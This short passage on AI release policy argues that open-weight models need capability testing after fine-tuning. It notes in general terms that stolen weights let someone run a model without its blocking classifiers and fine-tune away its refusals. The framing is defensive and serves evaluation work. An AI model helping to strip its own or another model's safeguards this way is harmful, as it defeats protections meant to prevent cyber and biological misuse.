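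Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of when a model has an ability is too narrow for an open-weight release. It covers what users can get from the model by prompting but, as they note, not what someone with the weights could bring out by fine-tuning. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should therefore test the model both before and after fine-tuning.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can enforce safeguards that don't depend on the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards include separate classifiers that block risky requests, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers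 and fine-tune away its refusals.

An auditor can reduce the danger by publishing scores but keeping the altered weights and harmful outputs private. This protects a closed model better than an open one, since anyone can repeat the procedure on public weights. For an open model, the developer needs the results before release, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.
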